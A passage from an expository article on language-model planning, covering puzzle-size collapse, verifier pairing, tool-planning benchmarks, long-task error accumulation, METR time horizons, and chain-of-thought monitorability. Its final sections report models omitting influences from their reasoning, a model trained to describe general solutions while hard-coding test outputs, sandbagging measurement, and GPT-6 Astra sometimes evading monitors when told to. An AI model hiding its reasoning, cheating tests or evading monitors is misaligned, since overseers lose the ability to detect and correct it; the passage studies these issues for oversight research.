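If a model of this kind solves the puzzle 90% of the time at some number of disks, adding one disk doubles c and lowers accuracy to 44%. Another disk lowers it to 13%. The noise r stays the same throughout, although the curve looks like a sudden loss of ability. Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight repetitive tasks with about 200,000 prompts, and it fitted well in most cases and failed completely in one. The formula would also explain why supplying the algorithm did not help, since the errors arise in following the steps, but it does not explain why the models wrote less reasoning on the largest puzzles.

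Results from 2026 support the narrower finding that models fail on problems beyond a certain size. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, report sharp drops in accuracy on nine puzzles for models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. They define the collapse point as the puzzle size at which accuracy falls fastest. Any curve that starts high and ends low has such a point, so finding one does little to explain the cause. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 still collapsed without tools on problems with very long chains of dependent steps. Much of the collapse disappeared when they could run code.

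The broader conclusion that models cannot plan in general now looks wrong, since they have matched competition-winning planners on 360 new tasks, even with the names removed. The Apple result is still a reason to be wary of long sequences that a model works out without help. An agent with a code interpreter can often avoid these by writing a program, but not when each step needs a fresh judgement, as in reading a hotel's cancellation rules.

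### Pairing a model with a verifier

In response to the early failures, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues argued in a 2024 paper that language models cannot plan reliably by themselves but can still help, for instance by proposing plans or supplying knowledge about a domain. In their design, a separate program called a verifier checks each proposed plan. If it finds an error, such as a missing precondition, it reports the error to the model, which tries again. The user receives only a plan that has passed every check.

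This position makes one claim about models' ability to plan and another about whether their plans can be trusted. The first was reasonable for the models of 2022 and 2023, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's results contradict it. The second has held up much better. GPT-5 solved 205 of the 360 competition tasks, and its plans for the other 155 were missing or wrong. Without the validation program, a user would have had no sure way to tell which plans to accept. Classical planners don't have this problem because their search method rules out invalid plans.

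Verification can also be part of the planning process. Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, had a model write one Python program for a whole domain after seeing two small example problems. In every state, ordinary software lists the actions whose preconditions are met, and the model's program chooses among them. If the program picks an action that is not on the list, the software replaces it with a random one from the list. The run succeeds only when the goal is reached. A program full of mistakes may therefore never reach the goal, but any plan it returns is valid.

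These programs solved more competition problems in total than classical planners given the same time and memory. The model also has to do its heavy computation only once per domain. Surprisingly, it sometimes wrote better programs when the domain used meaningless symbols, which is further evidence against simple recall. Chen and colleagues (not the Chen who studied overtraining) think this finding needs more work.

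A verifier can check a plan only against the description of the world it is given. In Blocksworld that description is complete. For the traveller's trip, someone would have to write down the fare rules, the cancellation terms and the $300 limit, and the verifier would miss anything left out, just as the one for the Hangzhou trip did not check how tiring an itinerary was.

### Plans for tool use

Most requests to agents come in ordinary language, without a formal domain. In June 2026, Sun, Wang and colleagues (a different Sun from the one who compared effort settings) published *Agent Planning Benchmark*, which tests plans for such requests on 4,209 cases from 22 fields, some with images or video. In 1,109 cases, the model must write the whole plan before acting, including every tool call and its arguments. In another 900, it sees the record of a partly finished task and must choose the next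 one to three actions. The remaining cases add irrelevant tools, broken tools or impossible requests.

A language model judges whether each plan is logical, executable and complete. It compares the plan with a reference solution but should also accept other solutions that work. The table shows the share of plans it rated correct.

| Model | Whole plans | Next steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.5% | 77.4% |
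| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.3% | 80.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.1% | 77.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.0% | 69.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5% | 66.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.8% | 60.2% |
| GPT-4o | 19.5% | 57.6% |

GPT-5 leads GPT-4o by 55 percentage points on whole plans and by 20 on next steps. The larger gap on whole plans is consistent with reasoning mattering most when a model has to plan many steps ahead without feedback. The judge found logical errors, such as a step that comes before its prerequisite, in 36.4% of GPT-4o's whole plans and 6.3% of GPT-5's. GPT-4o also left out part of the task in 33.5% of its plans, compared with 2.9% for GPT-5. GPT-5's most common fault was breaking a condition in the request, which it did in 16.4% of its plans.

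The gap between GPT-5 and GPT-4o doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because GPT-5 is also over a year newer and had different training throughout. Comparisons that hold the model fixed show a much smaller effect, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 63.4% against 58.1% on formal problems, but they use older models and other tasks. All 12 models in the benchmark are also several releases behind GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so the scores are a poor guide to what the best current agents can do.

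The two columns also measure different things, since a correct whole plan covers an entire task and a correct next step covers one to three actions. If an agent got each of six decisions right 77.4% of the time, independently, it would get all six right only about 21% of the time (0.774⁶). An agent can often recover from a poor step, so it may complete the task more often than that. Every model also scored lower when it had to predict three actions instead of one.

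#### Irrelevant and broken tools

Sun and colleagues tested whether models choose tools carefully by taking 150 whole-plan tasks and 150 next-step tasks and adding two to ten tools that resembled the useful ones but did not help.

| Model | Whole plans, normal tools | Whole plans, irrelevant tools added | Next steps, normal tools | Next steps, irrelevant tools added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77.3% | 55.4% | 85.3% | 78.7% |
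| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 67.0% | 86.7% | 85.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.2% | 69.9% | 80.0% | 82.9% |
| GPT-4o | 26.7% | 21.4% | 73.3% | 69.6% |

GPT-5 lost 22 points on whole plans and 6.7 on next steps. Whole plans are probably more vulnerable because an early wrong tool can spoil every later step that depends on its result. GPT-5 also used irrelevant tools in its whole plans more often than any other model. GPT-4o lost only 5.3 points on whole plans, but it had few correct plans to begin with. It lost 20% of them, compared with 28% for GPT-5, so being good at planning did not stop GPT-5 from being distracted by irrelevant tools. Gemini 3 Pro had a smaller loss, which shows that not all strong models share this weakness.

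In the broken-tool cases, the researchers replaced an important result with an error message and made a substitute tool available. GPT-5 switched to the substitute in 76.3% of cases and GPT-4o in 42.3%. GPT-4o more often tried some other tool. Extended reasoning does not seem necessary for this kind of recovery, since a version of Qwen3-VL-235B that answers without it chose the substitute in 77.7% of cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash repeated the failed call in 24.3% of cases. This counts as a worse response on the benchmark, although a second attempt sometimes works with real software.

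#### Impossible tasks

A good planner should also detect when no plan can work. Sun and colleagues made solvable tasks impossible in four ways and counted how often each model declined.

| What makes the task impossible | GPT-5 | GPT-4o | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory conditions | 80% | 78% | 65% | 72% |
| Missing information | 40% | 39% | 43% | 19% |
| A necessary tool removed | 75% | 30% | 65% | 16% |
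| A necessary image missing | 89% | 64% | 16% | 53% |

GPT-5 does much better than GPT-4o when a tool or an image is missing, and about the same otherwise. Both models usually notice a contradiction in the request, but when a necessary fact is missing, they go ahead with a plan about 60% of the time. A traveller who forgot to say which trip to move might therefore get a confident plan for the wrong one. Yin and colleagues found that reasoning training made a small model invent tools, but GPT-5 declined in three quarters of the cases where a tool was missing, so a stronger reasoning model need not have that fault. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined in only 16% of those cases, despite being one of the better planners on solvable tasks.

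#### Revising a plan before acting

An agent that writes a whole plan can check it for mistakes before acting on it. When InternVL3.5-241B, an open-weight model, reviewed its whole plans against a list of common error types, its share of correct plans rose from 22.0% to 51.3%. Without the list, self-review raised the share to only 28.7%. Comments from a critic using the list raised it to 60.0%. When the model chose only the next step, the same self-review lowered its score from 79.3% to 72.0% because the model abandoned good decisions. Other models showed a similar pattern.

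Part of the gain on whole plans may be an artefact, because the error types on the list come from the benchmark's own grading scheme. Sun and colleagues tested whether revision helps an agent finish its work. They had three models carry out their plans on 200 tasks from ToolSandbox, a simulated set of phone-like tools, and 200 from τ²-bench, a customer-service test. Gemini 3 Pro criticised each plan once, and the tested model then revised it. On τ²-bench, the average reward and the judged plan quality changed as follows.

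| Model | Reward without a written plan | Reward with the first plan | Reward with the revised plan | Plans judged correct, before and after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 35.0%, 65.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 32.5%, 62.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 43.0%, 83.5% |

Revision improved the results for all three models, including on ToolSandbox. But Gemini 3 Pro is a stronger planner than any of them, so some of the benefit may come from its knowledge rather than from revision itself. The reward also rose far less than plan quality. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the judge accepted 81 more plans out of 200 after revision, but the gain in reward was equivalent to only 14 more successful tasks. Some of the tasks with newly accepted plans had probably succeeded already, because the agent repaired the faulty plan as it went along. In others,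 the agent failed to carry out a correct plan.

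## Carrying out long plans

An agent with a correct plan can still make mistakes carrying it out, and the risk grows with the number of steps. Suppose a company asks the traveller's agent to move 40 employees' trips by a week, with the same limit of $300 extra per trip. At six calls per trip, the job takes 240 calls. An agent that gets each call right 99% of the time has a 9% chance of making all 240 without an error. At 99.9% per call, the chance rises to 79%.

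### How errors add up

If each step succeeds with probability p, whatever happened before it, n steps all succeed with probability pⁿ. Setting this equal to a success rate s and solving for n gives the longest plan the agent can complete at that rate:

n = ln s / ln p

If each step succeeds independently with probability p and any failure ends the run, half of all runs complete about 69 steps when p is 99%, and about 693 when p is 99.9%. For 80% of runs to succeed, plans can be no longer than about 22 and 223 steps, respectively.

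*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) points out that progress can look slower than it is. Raising a model's accuracy per step from 99% to 99.5% hardly changes its score on a test of single steps, but it doubles the length of plan the model can complete half the time, to 138 steps. The next doubling takes only another quarter of a percentage point. The length of plans that models can complete may therefore grow exponentially while their scores on short tests barely move.

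The formula assumes that the agent never repairs an error. In practice agents often do, for example by switching to another tool when one fails. If an agent goes wrong on 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten of these errors, only 0.1% of steps do lasting damage, and half of its runs get through 693 steps without such damage instead of 69. Repair works best when something in the result looks wrong. A call to change_flight with the wrong date returns an ordinary confirmation, so the agent sees no sign of the error, and it has already given up the old seat.

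Errors are also not independent. Suppose the agent misunderstands the $300 limit in one job out of ten, gets all 40 trips wrong in those jobs, and makes no other mistakes. It gets 10% of trips wrong on average, yet 90% of jobs are flawless. If each trip instead had an independent 10% chance of error, only about 1.5% of jobs would be flawless (0.9⁴⁰). Predicting how often an agent will complete long jobs without error therefore requires knowing how its errors cluster as well as its average error rate per step.

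### Testing execution alone

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning. The model receives a dictionary that maps common five-letter words to numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn it gets one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The words serve as the plan and the dictionary contains all the necessary knowledge, so the model only has to carry out the steps.

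The first models tested answered directly, without reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best, Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would produce that result. The model's accuracy on the first turn was well above 95.5%, so it must have fallen in later turns.

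The growing context and the model's own mistakes could each explain the fall in accuracy. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the earlier answers in the context with invented ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. With an error-free history, accuracy was still lower than at the start, which is the effect of length. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. A likely cause is that language models learn to continue a text in the most probable way, and a record full of errors probably continues with another error.

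Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but even they got worse as the share of errors in the history rose.

When Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. Earlier errors still affected chat models that were only prompted to write out their steps. Reinforcement learning may have taught the Qwen3 models to aim for a correct result instead of a probable continuation. Or they may have had less to copy, because the software removed their reasoning from earlier turns and the new reasoning did not refer back to old answers. Many current agents keep earlier reasoning during a task, so earlier errors may affect them more than they affected these models.

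Reasoning also let models carry out far more steps in one turn. Sinha and colleagues measured the longest list of words, given all at once, that models could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four words without reasoning, whereas R1, which DeepSeek trained from the same base model, managed more than 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120 words, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean about one error in 10,000 steps, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's about one in 540. The gap between these 2025 models is much wider than on most tests of single answers.

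Sinha and colleagues likewise explain the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi as a failure to execute a plan that the models already had.

Adding numbers is much simpler than an agent's usual work, where several plans may be good and a mistake may be reversible. The test also gives no credit to a model that later corrects a wrong total. To see whether agents have the same weakness, Sinha and colleagues searched another group's descriptions of failed runs for agents that kept repeating an earlier mistake. They estimate that this happened in about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld. In one case, a shopping agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant products. These percentages are rough, since whether a step in such tasks was a mistake is partly a matter of opinion, and an agent may also repeat itself because it can't find an alternative.

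### Keeping the plan when the context fills

Long jobs also exceed what the model can read at once. If each call and its result take up 1,000 tokens, the 240 calls needed to move 40 trips take up 240,000, nearly twice DeepSeek-V3.2's limit. The harness has to remove some of this text before the job is finished, and the agent must still have its instructions and a record of its progress.

The most common remedy for a nearly full context is for the harness to ask the model for a summary of the work so far and replace the older messages with it. The model has to predict which details later steps will need. If it shortens "at most $300 extra" to "at most $300", the agent will reject almost every trip from then on, since a flight and a room together usually cost more than that. Each new summary also builds on the previous one. If a detail has a 95% chance of surviving each summary, it has about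 a 60% chance of surviving ten.

An agent can avoid this gradual loss by writing its plan and the user's conditions to a file, which keeps the exact wording. Anthropic's research system, for example, saves its plan outside the context. The file helps only if the agent rereads it at the right moment, and by then a note such as "room available from Tuesday" may no longer be true.

A task list is a shorter note that the agent updates as it works. It might show that trips 1 to 17 have been moved and trip 18 is waiting for a room. A harness can add the latest version to the end of the context in every cycle, so the agent always sees what remains. The list does not usually record why the agent rejected an option, so the agent may try that option again.

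The harness can also restart the agent with only the original request, the plan and the list. This removes old search results and mistakes. Restarting suits the 40 trips because no trip depends on another. Giving each trip to a subagent has much the same effect. Restarting is less suitable for tracking down a fault in a large program, because each attempt depends on what the earlier ones ruled out.

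Sinha and colleagues tried a simple version of this on their adding task. They let the 12-billion-parameter Gemma3 see only the most recent turns, and the fewer turns it saw, the longer it kept going. The task is unusually well suited to forgetting because the latest total contains everything the model needs, whereas an agent with a spending limit has to remember that limit from the first message.

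Asking models to recheck their work was less successful. Gemma3 models that wrote out their steps were more accurate at first, but the checking filled the context sooner, and their accuracy then dropped sharply. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved, and they sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking.

Notes can pass on mistakes as well as prevent them. In one of the failed ALFWorld runs, the agent's notes left out which objects it had already visited and what it had found there, and all its later notes left out the same things. The agent still had its goal but had lost the information it needed to pursue it.

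An agent can also drift from a goal that is still in its context. After searching for low fares for 20 trips, the traveller's agent might start choosing the cheapest dates, even though the request was to move each trip by exactly a week. Restoring a lost instruction fixes a bad summary, but it may not help here, because the instruction was never lost. Sinha and colleagues connect self-conditioning to earlier findings that models' personalities shift over long conversations, and that larger models shift more. They see the growing error rate as the same kind of drift, which would mean that an agent's recent behaviour can outweigh its original instructions. That is plausible, but their task of keeping a running total has only one goal, so the experiment does not test whether an agent abandons one goal for another.

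### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks an agent can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains that METR chose length because agents often seemed to have more trouble stringing actions together than carrying out any single step. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of the tasks it is expected to complete half the time, measured by how long they take a human expert.

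According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the measurement works like this.

1. METR pays skilled professionals to do each task as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
2. The agent attempts each task six times. Software and human reviewers look for attempts that cheated the scoring.
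3. METR fits a logistic curve, which has the shape of a flattened S, to the agent's success rate against the logarithm of human time.
4. The horizon is the point at which the curve crosses 50%.

One can write the curve as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where P(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a human time t, h is the horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls. With a horizon of four hours and b = 1, for example, the agent succeeds at 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. If the task were instead a chain of independent steps, with the number of steps proportional to human time, the same agent would complete only about 6% of 16-hour tasks (0.5⁴).

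METR's data give another reason to doubt the simple chain. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had been a coin toss, six attempts at a task would all have turned out the same way only about 3% of the time. GPT-5's success depended much more on the task than on luck.

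A four-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take human professionals. The agent is usually several times faster on the tasks it completes. The professionals are new to each task, so four hours is roughly what a new employee would need, and someone who already knew the project might be much quicker. METR leaves out work that splits easily into separate pieces, and it would count moving 40 trips as one short task done 40 times.

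#### Growth and its uncertainty

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the test from 170 to 228 tasks and found faster growth, with the horizon doubling every 131 days since 2023. Claude Opus 4.6 came out soon afterwards, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, as Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year.

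| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The intervals widen because the test has too few hard tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a human eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. By May 2026, METR was warning that horizon estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

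At 131 days per doubling, the horizon grows about sevenfold in a year, while at the original seven months it grows a little more than threefold. METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially.

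The growth rate seems more reliable than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a blogger who writes as ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the calculation without treating the human times as exact. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 if the human times were consistently off by as much as people typically differ. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, a possible bias that remains untested.

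Each doubling of the time horizon may not be an equal gain in ability, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) estimated how hard METR's tasks are for 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the systems, but above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid early growth in time horizons may have come from models passing through this range of nearly equal difficulty.

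#### Tasks that need judgement

Almost all the original tasks have answers that a program can check, and such tasks also suit reinforcement learning. Choosing a research direction is different, because it may take months to see that a choice was good. METR's update therefore included tasks that depend on judgement, and the results were weaker. Newsroom America describes two of these tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

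Models made some progress on designing tests. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 and other recent models "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". These ratings are hard to reconcile with a complete absence of useful designs, unless a design can pass the bar without being worth using. Matt Putz, who contributed to the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

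### Research tasks at OpenAI

METR sets the tasks in its test, whereas OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) examines tasks that the company's own researchers gave to agents in their daily work. An AI system reads the record of each session, estimates how long the task would have taken a human, and decides whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI leaves out sessions whose outcome is uncertain. Success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty, but the agents still needed a lot of guidance. Researchers stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

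OpenAI published a second *Research acceleration* report on 18 November. Udinmwen (2026) reported for the news site TechRadar that agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. Results varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks for inference, the software that runs finished models. Watching a training run may take hours but involves few decisions, so a task's length can be a poor guide to how much planning it needs.

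A success rate of 46% at two to four hours looks low beside METR's 12-hour estimate for a model released early in the year. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that, at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. The size of that gap is doubtful because METR did not measure the longer horizons, which Naam derived from models' scores on a general capability index. The direction of the gap is more credible, because OpenAI also found that its models did worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original ones, and METR's agents scored much lower when people judged their work as a whole than when automatic tests scored it.

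Differences between the two kinds of task would produce a gap. METR's instructions contain everything needed to do the task, while a researcher's request may assume knowledge of a project built up over months. Researchers also choose what to delegate, and OpenAI saw them hand over longer and more complex work as the agents improved, which can hold down the success rate.

Neither measure isolates planning. An agent may fail one of METR's eight-hour tasks because it lost an instruction or lacked knowledge, not only because it planned badly, and it may succeed despite a poor plan by repeatedly repairing it. OpenAI's figures leave out much of the planning, because a person has usually decided what to do and how to divide the work before the agent starts. High-level planning made up only a tiny share of the text that OpenAI's agents wrote. A direct test would give one group of agents a correct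 plan for each long task and let another group make its own. The difference in success rates would show how much worse agents do when they make their own plans. Sinha and colleagues supplied the plan in this way, but only for adding numbers.

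## Whether the written reasoning shows the plan

When an agent does something its user did not want, people can look for the plan in its reasoning trace, but the trace may not show it. Suppose the traveller's agent writes that Tuesday fits the budget and Monday does not, and then books Tuesday. The reasoning may have caused the booking, or the agent might have booked Tuesday whatever it had written. The agent could also have been swayed by something the trace leaves out, such as the hotel's page calling the Tuesday room "our most popular". Researchers call a trace faithful when it gives a true account of how the model reached its decision. Faithfulness is separate from monitorability, which is whether an observer could detect misconduct from the trace, such as the agent making up the total without comparing the prices.

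The answers can differ for the same trace. An agent might write "I'll guess the total" after its network had determined that it would guess. The sentence would have had no effect on the agent's actions, but an observer could still use it to catch the guess. Another trace might guide every step but omit the one influence the traveller would have objected to.

### Why hard tasks need written reasoning

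The main reason to expect a plan in the trace is that each pass through a transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a long enough chain of dependent steps has to go through the text, like the ball's position in the game with 200 cup moves. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, makes this argument. Models learn to write from human documents, so by default people can also understand the text.

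Korbak and colleagues distinguish this necessity from a propensity to think out loud. A model has to write something when a task exceeds what the network can do in one pass. On an easy task, it may write its reasoning out of habit, and training or a change of circumstances could remove that habit.

The argument shows that some of the working must appear in the written reasoning, but not that all of it will. The traveller's agent might have to write down ten room prices to compare them, but it could prefer one hotel for a reason that takes a single step and is never written down. A model could also, in principle, give ordinary words a meaning that people cannot decode. An agent can also keep intermediate results in its tool calls and their results, which stay in the context. An observer can read those too, but they show what the agent did, not why.

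The boundary between easy and hard also moves. As models learn to do more in a single pass, fewer tasks force them to write.

### Plans and influences that stay out of the trace

Even older models can make short plans without writing them down. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers examined the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a chat model, while it wrote rhyming couplets. After a first line ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active before the model wrote the first word of that line. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model wrote a different line, ending in "habit". This change is strong evidence that an internal plan affected the text, although the plan was very small, covering only the last word of one line.

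Another Anthropic study from 2025 tested whether traces include what influenced an answer. The researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. They examined the cases in which the hint had changed the model's answer. The hint appeared in Claude's reasoning in 25% of these cases and in R1's in 39%. For both models, it appeared less often on the harder of two sets of questions. Following a hint takes hardly any reasoning, however hard the question is, so this result is weak evidence against the argument from necessity. Korbak and colleagues cite both Anthropic studies as evidence that traces are incomplete, but argue that they can still be a useful safeguard.

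Researchers can test whether the trace causes the answer by cutting the trace short and seeing what changes. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) stopped traces at successive points and had the model continue several times from each one. They counted a passage as consequential if adding it changed the probability of the trace's own final answer by more than 10 percentage points, with at least 95% confidence. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, 41.9% of the traces from OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B contained at least one such passage. On SCRUPLES, a set of ethical judgements with two possible answers, only 15% of the traces from the smaller GPT-OSS-20B did.

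One would expect this gap if models rely on writing mainly for hard problems, though the two figures come from different models. The other traces may also have had an effect. Ten sentences that each shift the probability by five points would have a large combined effect, even though none of them would count individually.

A trace can also contain a plan that the model does not follow. Anwar and colleagues found partial traces in which a 7-billion-parameter model planned to comply with a harmful request, although its final answer was safe. They also deliberately trained a second model in a way that made its reasoning misleading. It often described a general solution to a programming problem and then wrote a program that only reproduced the expected test results. An observer who trusted the stated plans would have raised a false alarm about the first model and missed the second model's cheating.

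An agent may depart from its written plan simply because it loses track of it. The Crafter agent that Paglieri and colleagues trained, for example, left about 40% of its plans neither completed nor deliberately replaced. A mismatch between plan and action is therefore a reason to look more closely, but not proof of deceit.

### A score for monitorability

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour. The monitor is usually another language model, which may read the trace, the actions or both. Both a clearer trace and a more capable monitor improve the predictions.

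This standard is less strict than faithfulness. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, give the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing that 2 × 2 = 4. The trace leaves out a step, but a monitor that knows this fact can still follow the calculation.

OpenAI built 13 evaluations of three types. In an intervention test, researchers change something in the task, such as by adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can find the reason for the changed behaviour. In a process test, the problems have only a few possible solution routes, which experts have listed, and the monitor must identify the one the model took. In an outcome test, the monitor must predict a property that the researchers can establish independently, such as whether a program cheats its tests.

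The score, called g-mean², multiplies two rates:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of misconduct cases that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of other cases that it doesn't flag. A monitor that flags 80% of the misconduct and leaves 95% of the other cases unflagged has a g-mean² of 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. Accuracy is misleading when misconduct is rare. If an agent misbehaves in 1% of its tasks, a monitor that never flags anything is 99% accurate, but its g-mean² is zero. A monitor that flags a random share q of all cases has a g-mean² of q(1 − q), which is at most 0.25.

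A monitor with a good score can still raise many false alarms. If the monitor with a score of 0.76 checks 10,000 trajectories and 100 contain misconduct, it flags 80 of those and 495 harmless ones, so about 14% of its alarms are correct. This may be acceptable if an alarm leads to a quick second check, but not if each one stops a customer's job.

#### When there is nothing to detect

A model may give the hinted answer without relying on the hint, so intervention tests also need to estimate how often the hint made the difference. OpenAI runs each problem 30 times with the hint and 30 times without it. Suppose the hinted answer appears in 20% of the runs without the hint and 50% of the runs with it. The hint's effect is then 30 percentage points, and it accounts for about 60% of the hinted answers in the runs with the hint (0.30/0.50). The monitor should not be expected to find signs of the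 hint in the other 40% or so.

With 30 runs, chance differences can look like a real effect. This misled OpenAI in a test of sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly. Guan and colleagues found that the model had mostly stopped sandbagging late in a large reinforcement-learning run. The remaining apparent cases were ordinary mistakes, so the traces contained no intent to sandbag for the monitor to detect. The score therefore appeared to fall, as if the model were learning to conceal its sandbagging. Their new method uses 18 of the 30 runs to decide whether the effect is real and the other 12 to calculate the score. With this method, too few valid problems remained after about step 600 to report a score.

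### Length, reinforcement learning and size

OpenAI's December 2025 results were mostly reassuring. In almost every test, a monitor that read the trace did much better than one that saw only the actions and final answers. Longer reasoning made models easier to monitor. Monitorability rose early in two of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning runs and then stayed roughly level. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* finds that such early gains depend strongly on the training data, especially its variety and whether it includes practice in following instructions, so other developers may not see the same rise.

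OpenAI also trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of 100. At the same level of ability, a smaller model that reasoned for longer was generally easier to monitor than a larger one that reasoned briefly, probably because a larger network can do more of its reasoning inside each forward pass. A developer could therefore make monitoring easier by running a smaller model at higher effort, but this would take more computation and give slightly worse results. OpenAI calls these drawbacks a monitorability tax. The evidence for the size of this tax is weak, because OpenAI trained each model only once and the medium-sized one did not fit the trend.

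Monitorability also varied between subjects. It was very low on Scruples, which tests whether a monitor can detect undue agreement with the user. Anwar and colleagues likewise found few consequential passages in traces about ethical judgements. A model can adopt someone's opinion in a single step, so both results fit the view that traces are least informative when the task does not require them.

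Follow-up questions can sometimes reveal more about how a model reached its answer. OpenAI asked models such questions after they had answered, including whether they had used a hint. Reading the models' reasoning about these questions improved detection, especially when the original reasoning was short. Reading only the new answers helped less, because the models disclosed less in them than in their reasoning. If an agent has already changed a flight, follow-up questions can help explain the decision but come too late to prevent it.

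### GPT-6 Astra and recurrent depth

In March 2026, OpenAI described its models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, states that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. Astra also has more control over what it writes in its reasoning. In one test from its system card, on traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed instructions about its reasoning in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for Sol. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes avoid detection when testers told it to try.

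OpenAI saw no sign that Astra hides complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text. It concludes that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning, and notes that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. The limit to simple tasks is only partly reassuring, because an agent can reason openly in its trace about the difficult part of a task, such as comparing fares, and leave out a simple improper motive.

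Two days before the release, *The Information* reported that OpenAI had built part of Astra with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer. *LoopCD* (2026) explains that such a network runs the same block of layers several times, which adds depth without adding weights. For example, if a 60-layer network runs its middle 20 layers three times, a result can pass through 20 + 3 × 20 + 20 = 100 layers before the model has to write a token, with stored weights for only 60. This gets more out of a smaller model, but it also lets the model do more of its reasoning where nobody can read it.

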